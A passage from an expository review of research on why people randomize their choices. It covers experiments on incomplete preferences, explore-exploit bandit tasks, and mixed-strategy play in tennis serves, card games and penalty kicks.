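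Someone who thinks that the unknown urn gives her, for example, a 45 percent chance of winning is indifferent in one row at most. About half the participants left several rows to chance. When a sure payment replaced the unknown urn, hardly anyone left more than one row to chance, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The sure-payment result is hard to reconcile with *Ranges of Randomization*, in which more than three quarters of people randomized between a lottery and a range of sure sums. How the option is labeled may matter, since people may be willing to set a probability but reluctant to declare themselves indifferent in several rows.

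People may also leave several rows to chance because they like to hedge between a known risk and an unknown one. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, therefore gave a second task to participants who had left several rows to chance. About half of them behaved as if they had incomplete preferences, about a third as if they liked to randomize, and the rest fit both descriptions. That makes roughly a quarter to a third of all participants indecisive. Halevy and colleagues explain that the classification depends on what people would pay for the random device, and those who would pay nothing are counted as unable to rank the urns. But people who like to randomize might also pay nothing, because they can do it in their heads for free.

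#### Charging people to choose

Because people can flip a coin in their heads, Shi and colleagues charged them for choosing rather than for randomizing. They offered 175 students in Dalian two bets, one with a 70 percent chance of ¥24 and the other with a 25 percent chance of ¥80, and compared each bet with various sure sums and with lotteries that paid ¥100. For each comparison, a student could pay ¥0.10 (less than 2 US cents) to pick an option or let the computer pick one at random for free. Sixty-five percent let the computer pick at least twice in the same task.

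Saving the fee can't explain most of this. Suppose a student cares only about average winnings and values a bet at ¥15. If the sure sum is ¥16, the random pick is worth ¥15.50 and her own choice is worth ¥15.90 after the ¥0.10 fee, so she should pay to choose. She should take the random pick only for sums within ¥0.20 of her valuation, a range ¥0.40 wide. The students' ranges averaged ¥1.35 for the ¥24 bet and ¥4.74 for the ¥80 bet.

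The design still doesn't identify who cannot rank the options, since a person who likes mixtures would also take the free random pick. It may also miss some indecisive people. The woman in the table, for example, cannot rank A and B. A random pick between them has an average utility of 15.5 under one of her functions and 37.5 under the other, while A minus ten cents has almost 17 and almost 34. Each is better under one function, so she can't rank these two either, and the theory allows her to pay the fee.

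The students also chose directly between the two bets nine times, with other questions in between. If incomplete preferences caused inconsistency, students would vary their answers only when the sums they were unsure about for one bet overlapped with those for the other. The table shows how many students varied their answers.

| Ranges of sure sums left to the computer | Always chose the same bet | Chose both bets |
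|---|---|---|
| Overlapped for the two bets | 28 | 28 |
| Did not overlap | 59 | 60 |

Half of each group varied their answers, so the ranges did not predict who would be inconsistent. This resembles the weak link that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found between paying for a coin and varying one's answers. Shi and colleagues conclude that people's indecision depends on how the experimenter asks. For 28 percent of students, the sure sum they gave as their valuation of a bet fell outside their own range for that bet, which suggests that the ranges themselves are noisy.

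#### Putting off the choice

In other experiments people could decline to choose. In 2022 Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues compared people who had to choose with people who could put off the choice at a small cost. Those who could defer made more consistent choices, as we would expect if some inconsistency comes from forcing people to choose between options they can't rank. Nielsen and Rigotti likewise found that circular choices were much more common when people had to pick a gamble. Indifference and admitted indecision explained about a third of the circular choices.

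Halevy and colleagues list other reasons a person may put off a choice: a wish to keep her options open, a liking for randomization, unstable preferences and the cost of learning about the options. Conversely, someone who can't decide may guess to avoid paying the fee. Deferral may also make the remaining choices look more consistent because people may put off the close calls, where errors are most likely.

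Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, asked 308 people in Britain and Germany to choose from the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, again with the chance to avoid a choice at a small expected cost. People rarely avoided a choice, and did so mostly when no lottery was clearly best or the lotteries were complicated. By the last round, 57.5 percent chose as if they had a complete and consistent ranking, nearly twice the share in the first round, although they received no feedback. Participants avoided choices about as often at the end as at the beginning, so much of the early inconsistency probably did not come from indecision they were aware of.

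### Answers that no complete ranking allows

Halevy and colleagues looked for combinations of answers that a person with complete preferences would never give, to avoid interpreting any single answer as indecision. They showed 218 students in Toronto pairs of shapes and let them bet on which was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. Everyone prefers to bet on the larger shape, so tastes don't matter, and a student who hesitates must be unsure which one it is.

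For each shape, the students stated what known chance of winning the prize would be as good as a bet on that shape. They could give one number or a range. The experimenters then drew a chance of winning at random. If it was above the range, the student received a lottery with that chance, and if it was below, she received the bet. If it fell within the range, a coin toss decided between the two. Each student also chose between betting on the left shape and the right one, or set the odds of a mixture of the two bets.

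Suppose a student gives a range of 45 to 55 percent for both shapes. The combination looks reasonable, but it contradicts any complete preference under which mixing two good options never makes things worse:

1. Her range for the left shape includes 55 percent, so she likes a coin toss between the left bet and a 55 percent lottery at least as much as the lottery itself.
2. The same is true of the right bet.
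3. A coin toss between these two mixtures should then also be at least as good as the 55 percent lottery.
4. But half of the time she ends up with one of the two bets, chosen at random, which wins half the time whichever shape is larger. Her total chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55, or 52.5 percent.

She would therefore have to like a 52.5 percent chance at least as much as a 55 percent chance. This contradiction doesn't arise for a student who lets the coin decide because she can't rank the bet and the lottery.

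The students gave a single number for both shapes in 59 percent of rounds, and nearly all of these answers fit ordinary expected utility. They gave at least one range in the other 41 percent. In 43 percent of the rounds with a range (about a sixth of all rounds), no complete preference of the kind described could explain their answers. Seventy-three percent of students gave such answers at least once in twelve rounds, and 42 percent did so at least three times.

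Students mixed the two bets in 63 percent of rounds, and Halevy and colleagues also used the answers to work out why. Indifference could explain 32 percent of these cases and a liking for mixtures another 38 percent, but the remaining 30 percent fit neither. A constant taste for variety, as in the perturbed utility model, doesn't explain them either, because the same students gave ranges in some rounds and single numbers in others.

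One comparison separates indifference from indecision especially well. The students saw a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with practically the same areas. They bet correctly about as often on both, 58 percent for the squares and 55 percent for the rectangles. But they could compare the squares by looking at one side, while the rectangles differed in both length and width. For the squares, half the students said that each bet was worth exactly a 50 percent chance, and 32 percent gave a range. For the rectangles, 18 percent said 50 percent and 54 percent gave a range. People seem to find it harder to rank options that have several features to weigh, even when they bet correctly about as often.

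The design has its own incentive problem. Suppose a student reports 40 to 60 percent. When the drawn chance falls in that range, she gets the lottery half the time, with an average winning chance of 50 percent. If she reported exactly 50, she would also get the lottery half the time in that range, but only when its chance was above 50, so the average would be 55 percent. A student who works this out will report a single number even if she is unsure, so the experiment may miss some indecision. The experiment may also overstate indecision, because people using a slider with two handles may report a margin of error around a belief they would willingly act on.

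### Coins for life decisions

Steven Levitt studied people who could not make a personal decision and let a coin toss settle it. Some of the decisions were as serious as quitting a job or ending a relationship. The toss pointed either to making a change or to leaving things as they were. Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later.

People whose coin came up for a change were much more likely to make one than people whose coin came up for the status quo, and they reported being happier six months later. Because the coin assigned people to the groups at random, the difference can't be due to happier people choosing to change. It suggests that the change was, on average, the better option for people whom the coin could sway.

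Many participants did not follow the coin, so the result is weak evidence about people who would have ignored it. The data on what participants did and how happy they were also come mostly from their own reports. Those who had followed the coin and were pleased with the outcome may have been more willing to answer the surveys, and someone who has just left a job may want to believe that it was a good idea.

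The study's result fits Bewley's rule that people who cannot rank two options stay with what they have. Someone who will leave her job only if leaving looks better under every belief she takes seriously will turn down many changes that would have been good for her on average. But an ordinary fear of change would have the same effect, and Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about such decisions. The study also doesn't show that the people in it had incomplete preferences. Most of them probably didn't know how the change would turn out, but a person can be unsure of that and still have a definite view about which option is better on balance.

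## Choices that also gather information

Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to quit her job cannot know what life will be like afterward until she tries it. Lotteries with stated payoffs leave little to learn, but when a choice brings feedback, it can make sense to take the option that currently looks worse to learn more about it.

Psychologists study such choices with bandit tasks, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. In the two-armed version, a person repeatedly picks one of two machines and sees what it pays, without knowing the average payoffs in advance. The person can exploit, by playing the machine that looks better so far, or explore, by playing the other one to learn more about it.

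Suppose she begins by estimating both machines' averages at 0 points, give or take a standard deviation of 10. Single payoffs scatter around a machine's average with a variance of 10. These are the starting values of a model that Samuel Gershman fitted in 2018, as *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* sets it out. She plays the left machine once and wins 6 points. She should move her estimate toward 6 by the fraction

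K = 100 / (100 + 10) ≈ 0.91,

which takes it to 5.45. The variance of her belief shrinks by the same fraction, from 100 to 9.1, so its standard deviation is now 3.0. Her estimate for the right machine is still 0, with a standard deviation of 10.

With one choice left, she should play left, because she could not use anything she learned from playing right. With six choices left, she does better to try the right machine once and then stay with whichever looks better. On that first choice she earns 5.45 fewer points on average than if she had played left. But the right machine may turn out to be much better, and being able to switch to it adds about 1.68 points on average to each of the five remaining choices, or 8.4 points in all. On average, she therefore ends up about 3 points ahead of someone who plays left six times.

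### Bonuses, softmax and sampling

That calculation was easy only because the plan was simple. Computing the best possible plan is infeasible for most bandit problems, so researchers have looked for simpler rules that people might follow.

One rule adds a bonus for uncertainty. A player scores each machine as her estimate of its payout plus c times the standard deviation of her belief, then plays the higher-scoring one. With c = 1, the left machine scores 5.45 + 3.0 ≈ 8.5 and the right one scores 10, so she plays right. Psychologists call this directed exploration, and it involves no randomness.

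Random exploration relies on variable choices. Under the softmax rule with β = 0.155 per point, she plays the left machine 70 percent of the time and the right machine the other 30 percent, so she learns about the right machine without aiming to.

Thompson sampling, which W. R. Thompson proposed in 1933, ties the randomness to what she knows. She draws a value for each machine at random from her belief about it, then plays the machine with the higher draw. If her beliefs follow bell curves, with estimates mL and mR and standard deviations sL and sR, then

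P(left) = Φ[(mL − mR) / √(sL² + sR²)],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. Here that is Φ(5.45/10.44), or 70 percent, the same as under softmax. The two rules part company as she learns more. The table shows how often she plays left.

| Plays so far | Estimate for left minus estimate for right | Bonus (c = 1) | Softmax (β = 0.155) | Thompson sampling |
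|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left once, right never | 5.45 | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Left once, right never | 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Each once | 5.45 | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Each ten times | 5.45 | 100% | 70% | almost 100% |

Someone who follows the softmax rule keeps playing the worse machine 30 percent of the time, long after she has stopped learning anything from it. Someone who uses Thompson sampling explores a lot at first and then almost stops.

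Gershman used differences of this kind to separate directed from random exploration. Imagine a curve showing how often a person plays left as the gap between her estimates grows. A bonus for uncertainty shifts the curve sideways, because she favors the less familiar machine even when her estimates are equal. Thompson sampling leaves the curve centered but flattens it when she is unsure about the machines. Gershman found both effects in two experiments. The model that fitted best combines them:

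P(left) = Φ[w × (mL − mR)/√(sL² + sR²) + c × (sL − sR)].

With w = 1 and c = 0.1, she would play left 43 percent of the time in the situation in the table's first row. In a later experiment, Gershman independently varied the difference in uncertainty between the options and their total uncertainty. The difference controlled directed exploration, and the total controlled random exploration. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, scanned 31 people's brains and traced the two quantities to different parts of the right prefrontal cortex.

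People also seem to use simpler rules, such as favoring an option they have never tried or occasionally picking without regard to value. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* reports that people combine these rules with the more demanding strategies.

The curve could flatten even if people don't randomize on purpose. A person who tries to play the better machine, but recalls each estimate with an error as large as her uncertainty about it, follows exactly the formula for Thompson sampling. Such errors are unsurprising when people know little about the options. To test whether the variability has a purpose, an experimenter has to change how useful exploring is without changing what the person knows.

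### One choice left or six

*Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) uses a task called the Horizon Task. Participants play many short games, each with two new machines that pay between 1 and 100 points. The experimenter decides which machine they use for the first four plays of a game, and then they choose freely, either once or six times. The researchers compare the first free choice in the two kinds of game, when participants have seen the same sort of evidence and only the number of remaining choices differs.

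The four instructed plays separate directed from random exploration. In some games a participant sees one payoff from one machine and three from the other, and a preference for the machine seen once indicates directed exploration. In the other games she sees two payoffs from each, so neither machine is more informative, and random exploration is measured by how often she picks the one with the lower average. The evidence for exploration is the change in these choices between short and long games. As *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains, a person with only one choice can't benefit from what she learns, so short games serve as a baseline. Carelessness alone would affect both kinds of game, so it wouldn't explain a difference between them.

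Participants sought more information when they had six choices left, and their choices were also noisier. Wilson and colleagues concluded that people can control how variable their choices are and use that variability to explore. Variability that came only from errors, such as a slip of the finger or a misread number, should not depend on how many choices remain.

This is a good argument that something other than plain noise affects these choices, but the randomness does not help participants much in the games that measure it. After seeing two payoffs from each machine, a participant learns equally much from playing either one again, so she gains nothing by choosing the one with the lower average, however many choices remain. If people do randomize strategically here, they are following a general rule of varying their choices more when there is time to benefit, even though it does not help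 them in these games.

The number of remaining choices could also affect noise even if people have no wish to explore. The best choice is harder to work out in a long game, so people may make larger errors, and they may also pay less attention. In the version of the task used in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026), the screen shows the length of the game before the four instructed plays. A participant who knows she will have six choices might watch those plays less carefully because she can find out more later. That would be sensible, but she would be saving effort rather than randomizing in order to learn.

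Another finding makes it harder to conclude that people explore more in longer games in order to gather information. In *Individual differences in strategic exploration may reflect rational consideration of learning* (Nussenbaum and Daw, 2024), 163 adults picked apples from two trees, with one or four free choices after the instructed ones. In half the blocks, participants also saw the apple they would have got from the other tree, so they received the same information whatever they chose and had no reason to explore. They still favored the less familiar tree more in long games than in short ones, and the effect was not significantly smaller than in the ordinary blocks.

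Nussenbaum and Daw suggest that participants learned less from the apples they only saw than from the ones they picked. They gave the apples they only saw about 77 percent as much weight on average, so picking the unfamiliar tree might still have helped them. The participants who learned most from these apples also reduced their exploration the most. But participants may instead have used the length of the game as a rough cue for exploring, or taken more risks when they knew they had more choices to come. All these games had one instructed play of one tree and three of the other, so they can't show whether random exploration would persist in the same way.

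*Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* compared people's behavior in the Horizon Task with how much they discount future rewards. Exploring is an investment, so impatient people should do less of it. Discounting correlated only with directed exploration, which suggests that random exploration may not be an investment in the same sense.

### Errors in learning

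Some researchers think that much of what looks like exploration comes from mistakes in keeping track of payoffs. The idea grew out of experiments on perception. In 2016 Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues gave people a version of a weather-prediction task that required combining several uncertain cues, the tilts of striped patches, to decide which answer was most likely correct. *Noise in Cognition* describes how the researchers compared errors at three stages. People could misperceive a patch, combine it incorrectly with the previous ones, or err when picking an answer.

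Errors in combining the cues accumulate. If each cue adds an independent error, the total error is twice as large with four cues as with one, whereas an error in the final pick stays the same size however many cues there are. Changing the number of cues therefore helps to show at which stage the errors arise. Errors in combining the cues explained almost all of the participants' departures from ideal reasoning. *Noise in Cognition* cautions that some of these departures might come from deterministic calculations, since a person who always uses the same faulty shortcut also departs from the ideal.

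In 2019 Findling, Wyart and colleagues applied this idea to bandit tasks. In the usual model, a person updates her estimate of a machine exactly and then chooses with softmax noise. In theirs, each update is itself imprecise:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff − old estimate) + error.

The fraction α is her learning rate, and the error tends to be larger when the payoff surprises her more. For example, she thinks the left machine pays 60 points on average, gets 80 from it and has a learning rate of 0.5. Exact learning would raise her estimate to 70. If the error has a standard deviation of 10 points and she values the right machine at 65, then 31 percent of the time she will think the right machine is better and play it for that reason. A researcher who assumed exact learning would see her give up 5 points almost a third of the time and conclude that she was exploring, or that she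 chose sloppily with a β of about 0.16 per point.

Noise at the moment of choice is new each time, so a slip on one trial doesn't help predict the next choice, but noise in learning leaves an error in a person's estimate of the payoffs. That error fades only as the person sees more payoffs, so the same mistake tends to recur for a while. Findling and colleagues concluded that most choices of the apparently worse option came from learning noise, which would mean that people often explore without knowing it. Activity in a region at the front of the brain and widening of the pupils also predicted how much learning varied from trial to trial.

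That conclusion covers only part of the variability, and the rest does seem to respond to circumstances. In *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, people in a more volatile environment made more variable choices but learned more precisely, so a lapse in concentration can't explain both changes.

*Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* reports that adolescents and adults adjusted the randomness of their choices to the volatility of their surroundings much as an ideal learner would, and collected more rewards as a result. Anxiety impaired this adjustment. However, the same participants lowered their learning rates where an ideal learner would have raised them. It would be odd for people to be good at choosing how random to be but poor at the simpler task of choosing how quickly to learn, so part of the apparent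 skill may be learning errors that the fitted model counts as randomness in choice.

### Playing the same game twice

Wang and Wilson looked for a different kind of hidden error. Suppose a participant in the Horizon Task gives too much weight to the last payoff she saw. She will sometimes pick the machine with the lower average, and a model that uses only the averages will treat this as noise, even though her choice was determined entirely by what was on the screen. To detect such errors, they repeated each game several minutes later without telling participants, using the same instructed plays with the same payoffs in the same order.

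A participant whose choices depended only on what the screen showed would choose the same machine both times she played the same game. If the noise were entirely new each time, a participant who picked the machine with the lower average 30 percent of the time would change her answer in 42 percent of repeated games. Birnbaum's experiments with repeated questions use the same reasoning, except that the stable part of a person's choices is a preference there and can be a mistake here.

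The 65 students in the main analysis changed their answers less often than fully random noise implies, but far more often than never. They also changed them more often in long games than in short ones. Wang and Wilson then fitted a model in which a participant picks the right machine if

difference in averages + information bonus + side bias + stimulus noise + fresh noise

is positive. The stimulus noise has the same value in both versions of a game, and the fresh noise does not. The stimulus noise made up about 14 percent of the total variance, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 29 percent.

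The 14 percent share for stimulus noise is a lower bound. When Wang and Wilson simulated data with known amounts of each kind of noise, their method underestimated the standard deviation of the stimulus noise by about a third. Correcting for that would raise its share to roughly a quarter. The fresh noise also includes everything unrelated to the payoffs that changed between the two versions, such as where the participant was looking, whether she was fidgeting and what she remembered from earlier games. So at most 86 percent of the noise could be truly random.

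Replaying games rules out a stable shortcut as the main source of variability, but it can't distinguish deliberate randomness from error. People will change their answers whether they randomize in order to explore or make a new learning error each time.

Both kinds of noise grew with the horizon by about the same ratio, which Wang and Wilson take as a clue to the mechanism. Suppose the difference in averages counts only half as much in long games. If choices depend only on the relative sizes of the terms, as they do under the softmax rule, this has the same effect as doubling all the other terms in the sum, including both noises and the information bonus. A weaker response to reward would therefore by itself look like more directed exploration. Wang and Wilson favor this explanation because a single change accounts for both increases in noise, but something that amplified both noises equally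 would fit as well.

Response times offer some help in identifying why choices vary. Wilson had earlier fitted the drift-diffusion model to choices and response times together, and found that most of the extra variability in long games came from a weaker signal relative to noise. Little came from participants settling for less evidence. In contrast, *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* suggests that older adults explore less at random because of a difference in how much evidence they require before they answer. Changes in random exploration may therefore have different causes in different groups.

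In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), who include Wilson, looked for hidden patterns in a much larger dataset. They pooled about 1.27 million Horizon Task trials from 1,392 people and trained neural networks to predict the choices. The networks fitted better than the traditional model, so that model had been counting some regular behavior as noise. But even for the networks, choices were harder to predict in long games than in short ones. They conclude that random exploration is substantially random.

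That makes it unlikely that the extra variability comes only from a poor model. It leaves open whether people become more variable in order to explore, because errors would also be unpredictable. A good test would combine Nussenbaum and Daw's extra feedback with games in which both options have had two plays. If people are variable on purpose, the extra variability in long games should disappear once their choices no longer affect what they learn. If they make more errors because long games are harder or seem to need less attention, it should remain.

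### What a softmax fit gets wrong

Researchers often fit the softmax rule to bandit choices and interpret β, the inverse temperature, as a measure of exploration. *Expecting the unexpected*, a review of how learning under uncertainty develops with age, notes that β can also reflect decision noise, which is sometimes hard to distinguish from exploration. *Beyond reward learning deficits*, a study of early psychosis, treats high decision noise and random exploration as the same thing. The distinction matters for patients because exploration is a strategy, while decision noise is an impairment.

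The fit can also give wrong values. Suppose a player sees two machines whose averages differ by 10 points. She plays the better one 84 percent of the time with one choice left, and 70 percent of the time with six left. The first figure implies a β of 0.166 per point. If a researcher assumes that β is the same in both games, the second figure implies a gap of only 5.1 points, even though the player's opinion of the machines is the same in both games.

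When the options are not equally familiar, the fit can even reverse their order. Suppose the person who has won 6 points from the left machine and never played the right one adds a bonus of one point per point of standard deviation, then chooses by softmax with β = 0.155. She plays right 56 percent of the time. A researcher who knew her β but left out the bonus would infer that she values the right machine 1.5 points above the left, although she expects it to pay 5.45 points less. The difference is what the information is worth to her. It disappears when she has one choice left, so anyone who used the fitted values to choose for her then would pick the wrong machine.

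To avoid this, the researcher has to model what the player has seen and how many choices she has left, or rely on choices made when she had nothing more to gain from learning. Even those last choices reflect her estimates of the payoffs, including any errors. If she has mistakenly learned that the right-hand machine pays more, she will choose it on her last play too, and would regret it if she knew the true averages.

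## Randomizing against an opponent

Exploring is one good reason to vary one's choices, and facing an opponent who would benefit from knowing them in advance is another. If a tennis player always serves to the same side, her opponent can wait there, so she does better to vary her serves unpredictably.

In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, Walker and Wooders treat each point as a simple game in which the server aims at the receiver's left or right and the receiver simultaneously leans toward one side. Their illustrative figures give the server's chance of winning the point, whether on the serve or in the rally that follows.

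| | He leans left | He leans right |
|---|---|---|
| She serves to his left | 58% | 79% |
| She serves to his right | 73% | 49% |

If she always serves left, he will lean left, and she will win 58 percent of points. If she always serves right, he will lean right, and she will win 49 percent. Suppose instead that she serves left with probability q, choosing independently on each point. When he leans left, she wins with probability 0.58q + 0.73(1 − q), or 0.73 − 0.15q. When he leans right, she wins with probability 0.79q + 0.49(1 − q), or 0.49 + 0.30q. He will lean whichever way gives her the smaller chance, so she does best when the two chances are equal. That happens at q = 8/15, or about 53 percent, and she then wins 65 percent of points whichever way he leans.

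The receiver can do the same calculation. If he leans left with probability p, she wins 0.79 − 0.21p of her left serves and 0.49 + 0.24p of her right serves. If he leans left two thirds of the time, she wins 65 percent of either serve. A mixed strategy is a choice among actions with set probabilities. The two players' mixed strategies form a mixed equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing only their own. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, economists also call this minimax play.

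Each player's probabilities depend on how the opponent can respond, so they don't measure how much the player likes each action. In the 1974 Wimbledon match in Walker and Wooders's data, Stan Smith served left 66 times and right 10 times from one side of the court. He won 68 percent of points on left serves and 70 percent on right serves. Under the softmax rule, the 66 to 10 split would imply a strong preference for the left serve, although the two worked about equally well.

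A player can use an option less often after it improves. Suppose the server improves her left serve, so that it wins 89 percent of points instead of 79 when the receiver leans right. He then has to guard his left more, and in the new equilibrium she serves there only 44 percent of the time. Someone who judged her serves by how often she used them would wrongly conclude that the left one had become worse.

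### Equal success and no pattern

Researchers cannot see the payoffs of a real tennis point, but they can test for equilibrium in two ways. One is to check whether the server wins equally often with each serve. If the receiver leaned left only half the time, the server would win 68.5 percent of left serves and 61 percent of right ones. Comparing the server's win rates therefore tests whether the receiver is mixing correctly, even though researchers do not record what the receiver does.

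The other test checks for patterns in the order of the serves. Strict alternation gives a 50/50 split but is easy to predict. Walker and Wooders counted runs, which are unbroken series of serves to one side. Random ordering of a left serves and b right serves produces 1 + 2ab/(a + b) runs on average. In the 1982 Wimbledon final, Jimmy Connors served left 32 times and right 46 times from one side of the court, which gives an expected count of about 39 runs. He had 49, and a count that high would happen by chance about once in a hundred times.

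### Cards in the laboratory

In *Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games* (O'Neill, 1987), 25 pairs of people played a card game 105 times. In each round, both players chose an Ace, a Two, a Three or a Joker, and the winner got a nickel. One player won if both chose the Joker or if they chose different number cards. Otherwise, the other player won. In equilibrium, both choose the Joker 40 percent of the time and each number card 20 percent of the time. Because there are only two outcomes, winning or losing a nickel, the solution doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk.

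O'Neill found that the average frequencies and the proportions of wins were almost exactly as predicted, but individual players differed more than predicted. In Walker and Wooders's figures for the 50 players, the average player chose the Joker 39 percent of the time, but individual shares ranged from 16 to 72 percent. If everyone had played the equilibrium mixture, about 95 percent of the players would have had shares between 31 and 49 percent.

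In *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, Brown and Rosenthal (1990) reanalyzed O'Neill's data and found less support for the minimax theory than he had. People's choices depended on their own earlier choices, and several players also responded to their opponents' past moves. Players did not get closer to equilibrium with experience.

Walker and Wooders later tested the same data. At the 5 percent significance level, chance alone should make about 2.5 of 50 players fail each test. Ten players failed the test of equal success, and 15 failed the test for patterns, 13 of them because they switched too often. One player switched between the Joker and the number cards 78 times out of a possible 104, when about 52 would be normal. Another player, whose opponent chose the Joker 72 percent of the time, won 83 percent of the rounds in which he chose the Joker himself and 21 percent of the others, yet he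 chose it only a third of the time.

People are generally bad at producing random sequences. Walker and Wooders cite a 1972 survey by the psychologist W. A. Wagenaar, who found that people who try to be random usually switch too often. But Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu reported in 1992 that people came closer to randomness when they played against an opponent than when experimenters told them to produce a random sequence. An opponent gives people a reason to avoid patterns, and keeping track of the opponent may distract them from balancing their own past choices.

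Poor randomizing doesn't seem to fully explain the laboratory results. Shachat (2002), in *Mixed strategy play and the minimax hypothesis*, elicited the mixtures that people wanted to play in O'Neill's game. Their choices still did not match the equilibrium.

### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

Laboratory players have little practice and little at stake, so economists turned to professional athletes. Walker and Wooders recorded about 3,000 first serves from ten important men's matches. They treated each match as four games, one for each combination of server and side of the court. The server's success differed between left and right at the 5 percent level in only one of the 40 games, and chance alone would produce about two such differences. But the players switched sides too often to be choosing at random, though the excess was smaller than among O'Neill's participants.

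With so few serves per game, this test can miss departures from equilibrium. In Walker and Wooders's simulations, it had a 58 percent chance of detecting receivers who leaned left half the time instead of two thirds. Walker and Wooders also chose long matches to get enough data, and acknowledge that some may have been long because both players were playing the equilibrium. *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon* reports that a broader set of men's, women's and junior matches passed all the same tests, but suggests that players may be following simple rules based on their past serves and how well those worked.

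*Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) used far more data, with 465,262 serves from over 3,000 professional matches, recorded by the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system between 2005 and 2009. The table shows the overall figures for first serves, with left and right as the server sees them. The deuce court is the server's right-hand side and the ad court is the left.

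| First serves | Share to the left | Points won, left | Points won, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, deuce court | 45.1% | 65.0% | 64.7% |
| Men, ad court | 46.2% | 63.9% | 63.8% |
| Women, deuce court | 47.1% | 57.9% | 56.6% |
| Women, ad court | 52.1% | 56.6% | 56.0% |

Totals like these could hide differences between matches, so Gauriot and colleagues also tested every combination of match, server and court. Their test has a random element, so they ran it 10,000 times on the same data. It rejected equal success at the 5 percent level only once for men's first serves, but in 45 percent of runs for women's. The departures from equal success came from matches in which the woman receiving was ranked below the sample median. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that the faster serves in men's tennis put a receiver who leans the wrong way at a greater disadvantage, so few men who do this reach the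 top tournaments.

Men and women switched sides too often. The average correlation between one serve and the next was −0.086 for men and −0.150 for women, and it was weaker for higher-ranked men. Gauriot and colleagues calculate that, among players who serve to each side half the time, a man who has just served right does so again 42 percent of the time, and a woman 34 percent. These figures seem too low, because they assume an even split after a left serve rather than overall. With an even split overall, the correlations imply about 46 percent for men and 42.5 percent for women.

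This habit would be hard to exploit. Suppose a woman serves to each side half the time in Walker and Wooders's game, and repeats her last direction 42.5 percent of the time. If her opponent doesn't know about the habit, his best reply is to lean right every time, and she wins 64.0 percent of points. If he knows, he can lean toward the side she didn't just serve to, and she wins 63.1 percent. Even professionals may not notice a difference of about one point in a hundred. Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Randomization and serial dependence in professional tennis matches*, also found that serves depend on earlier ones, using about a hundred times as much data as the early studies.

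Penalty kicks in soccer seem to fit the theory better. In *Professionals play minimax*, Palacios-Huerta (2003) studied 1,417 kicks and found that players scored equally often with each choice and showed no pattern in the order of their kicks. Scoring rates differed at the 5 percent level for only two of the 22 kickers. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose studied 459 kicks in the French and Italian leagues and found that players' choices fit the theory's general predictions, including that kickers aim for the center more often than goalkeepers stay there.

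Gauriot and colleagues point out that kickers usually face a different goalkeeper each time, so one player's kicks come from different games with different equilibrium mixtures. The lack of a pattern may also be due to the long gaps between kicks. A kicker with 30 penalties in five years takes one every two months on average, whereas a tennis player serves again within a minute and remembers where the last ball went.

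### Do professionals keep the skill in the laboratory?

If professional athletes learn to randomize in general, they should also do it in games they have never seen. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij had professional soccer players play abstract games in a laboratory, and reported in 2008 that the players followed the equilibrium. Levitt, John List and David Reiley could not replicate this in 2010. In the same year Wooders reanalyzed the original data and argued that even those players had not followed it. Players who chose an action too often in the first half of the experiment tended to choose it too rarely in the second. This balancing makes a player's overall frequencies look right, but an opponent could exploit the pattern.

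The dispute suggests that an athlete's skill at randomizing may not carry over to other situations. A tennis professional has seen opponents punish predictable serves thousands of times, but this experience may not help her choose between cards. Her opponent in the card games may also be no better at spotting patterns than O'Neill's participants were.

### A tougher test of the best servers

Newer research questions whether even the best tennis players mix correctly. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied players including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in January 2025. They added serves aimed at the receiver's body as a third option and tested whether each direction gave the server the same chance of winning the whole service game, not just the point. This matters because a small advantage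 on each point becomes a larger one over a game. A server who wins 50 percent of points wins 50 percent of games, but one who wins 55 percent of points wins 62 percent of games.

For most of the leading players, Anderson and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that serves in different directions were equally successful. They estimated that Nadal would win 91.5 percent of his service games against Djokovic, instead of 71 percent, if he always chose the best direction for the situation. This estimate assumes that Djokovic would not adapt, though they acknowledge that he might do so quickly.

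Predicted gains of this size may also be partly due to chance. Suppose a server wins 65 percent of points with each of three serves, and a researcher has seen 70 serves of each kind. By chance, the serve with the best record will have won about 70 percent of its points on average. A researcher who took that figure as the true rate would predict a rise from 83 to 90 percent of service games won, although the server has nothing to gain. Anderson and colleagues allowed for errors in their estimates by repeating the calculation with many randomly altered versions of them. But they centered these versions on the original estimates, which doesn't remove the bias from picking the serve that looked best. Their statistical tests of equal success don't depend on the size of the predicted gains.

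Anderson and colleagues also argue that a server can have a pattern and still be in equilibrium. Walker and Wooders assumed that a serve's chance of success doesn't depend on the previous serve. But a receiver may return a ball better if the last one came to the same place, and then it makes sense for the server to switch more often. Anderson and colleagues call effects like this muscle memory. When they compared models for ten pairings of leading players, adding the directions of earlier serves improved predictions of the next serve's direction in seven pairings. It did not improve predictions of the serve's success enough to justify the extra complexity in any pairing. Their data may be too limited to detect a small effect, but the patterns look more like habit than a response to changing chances of success.

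### Private reasons or errors

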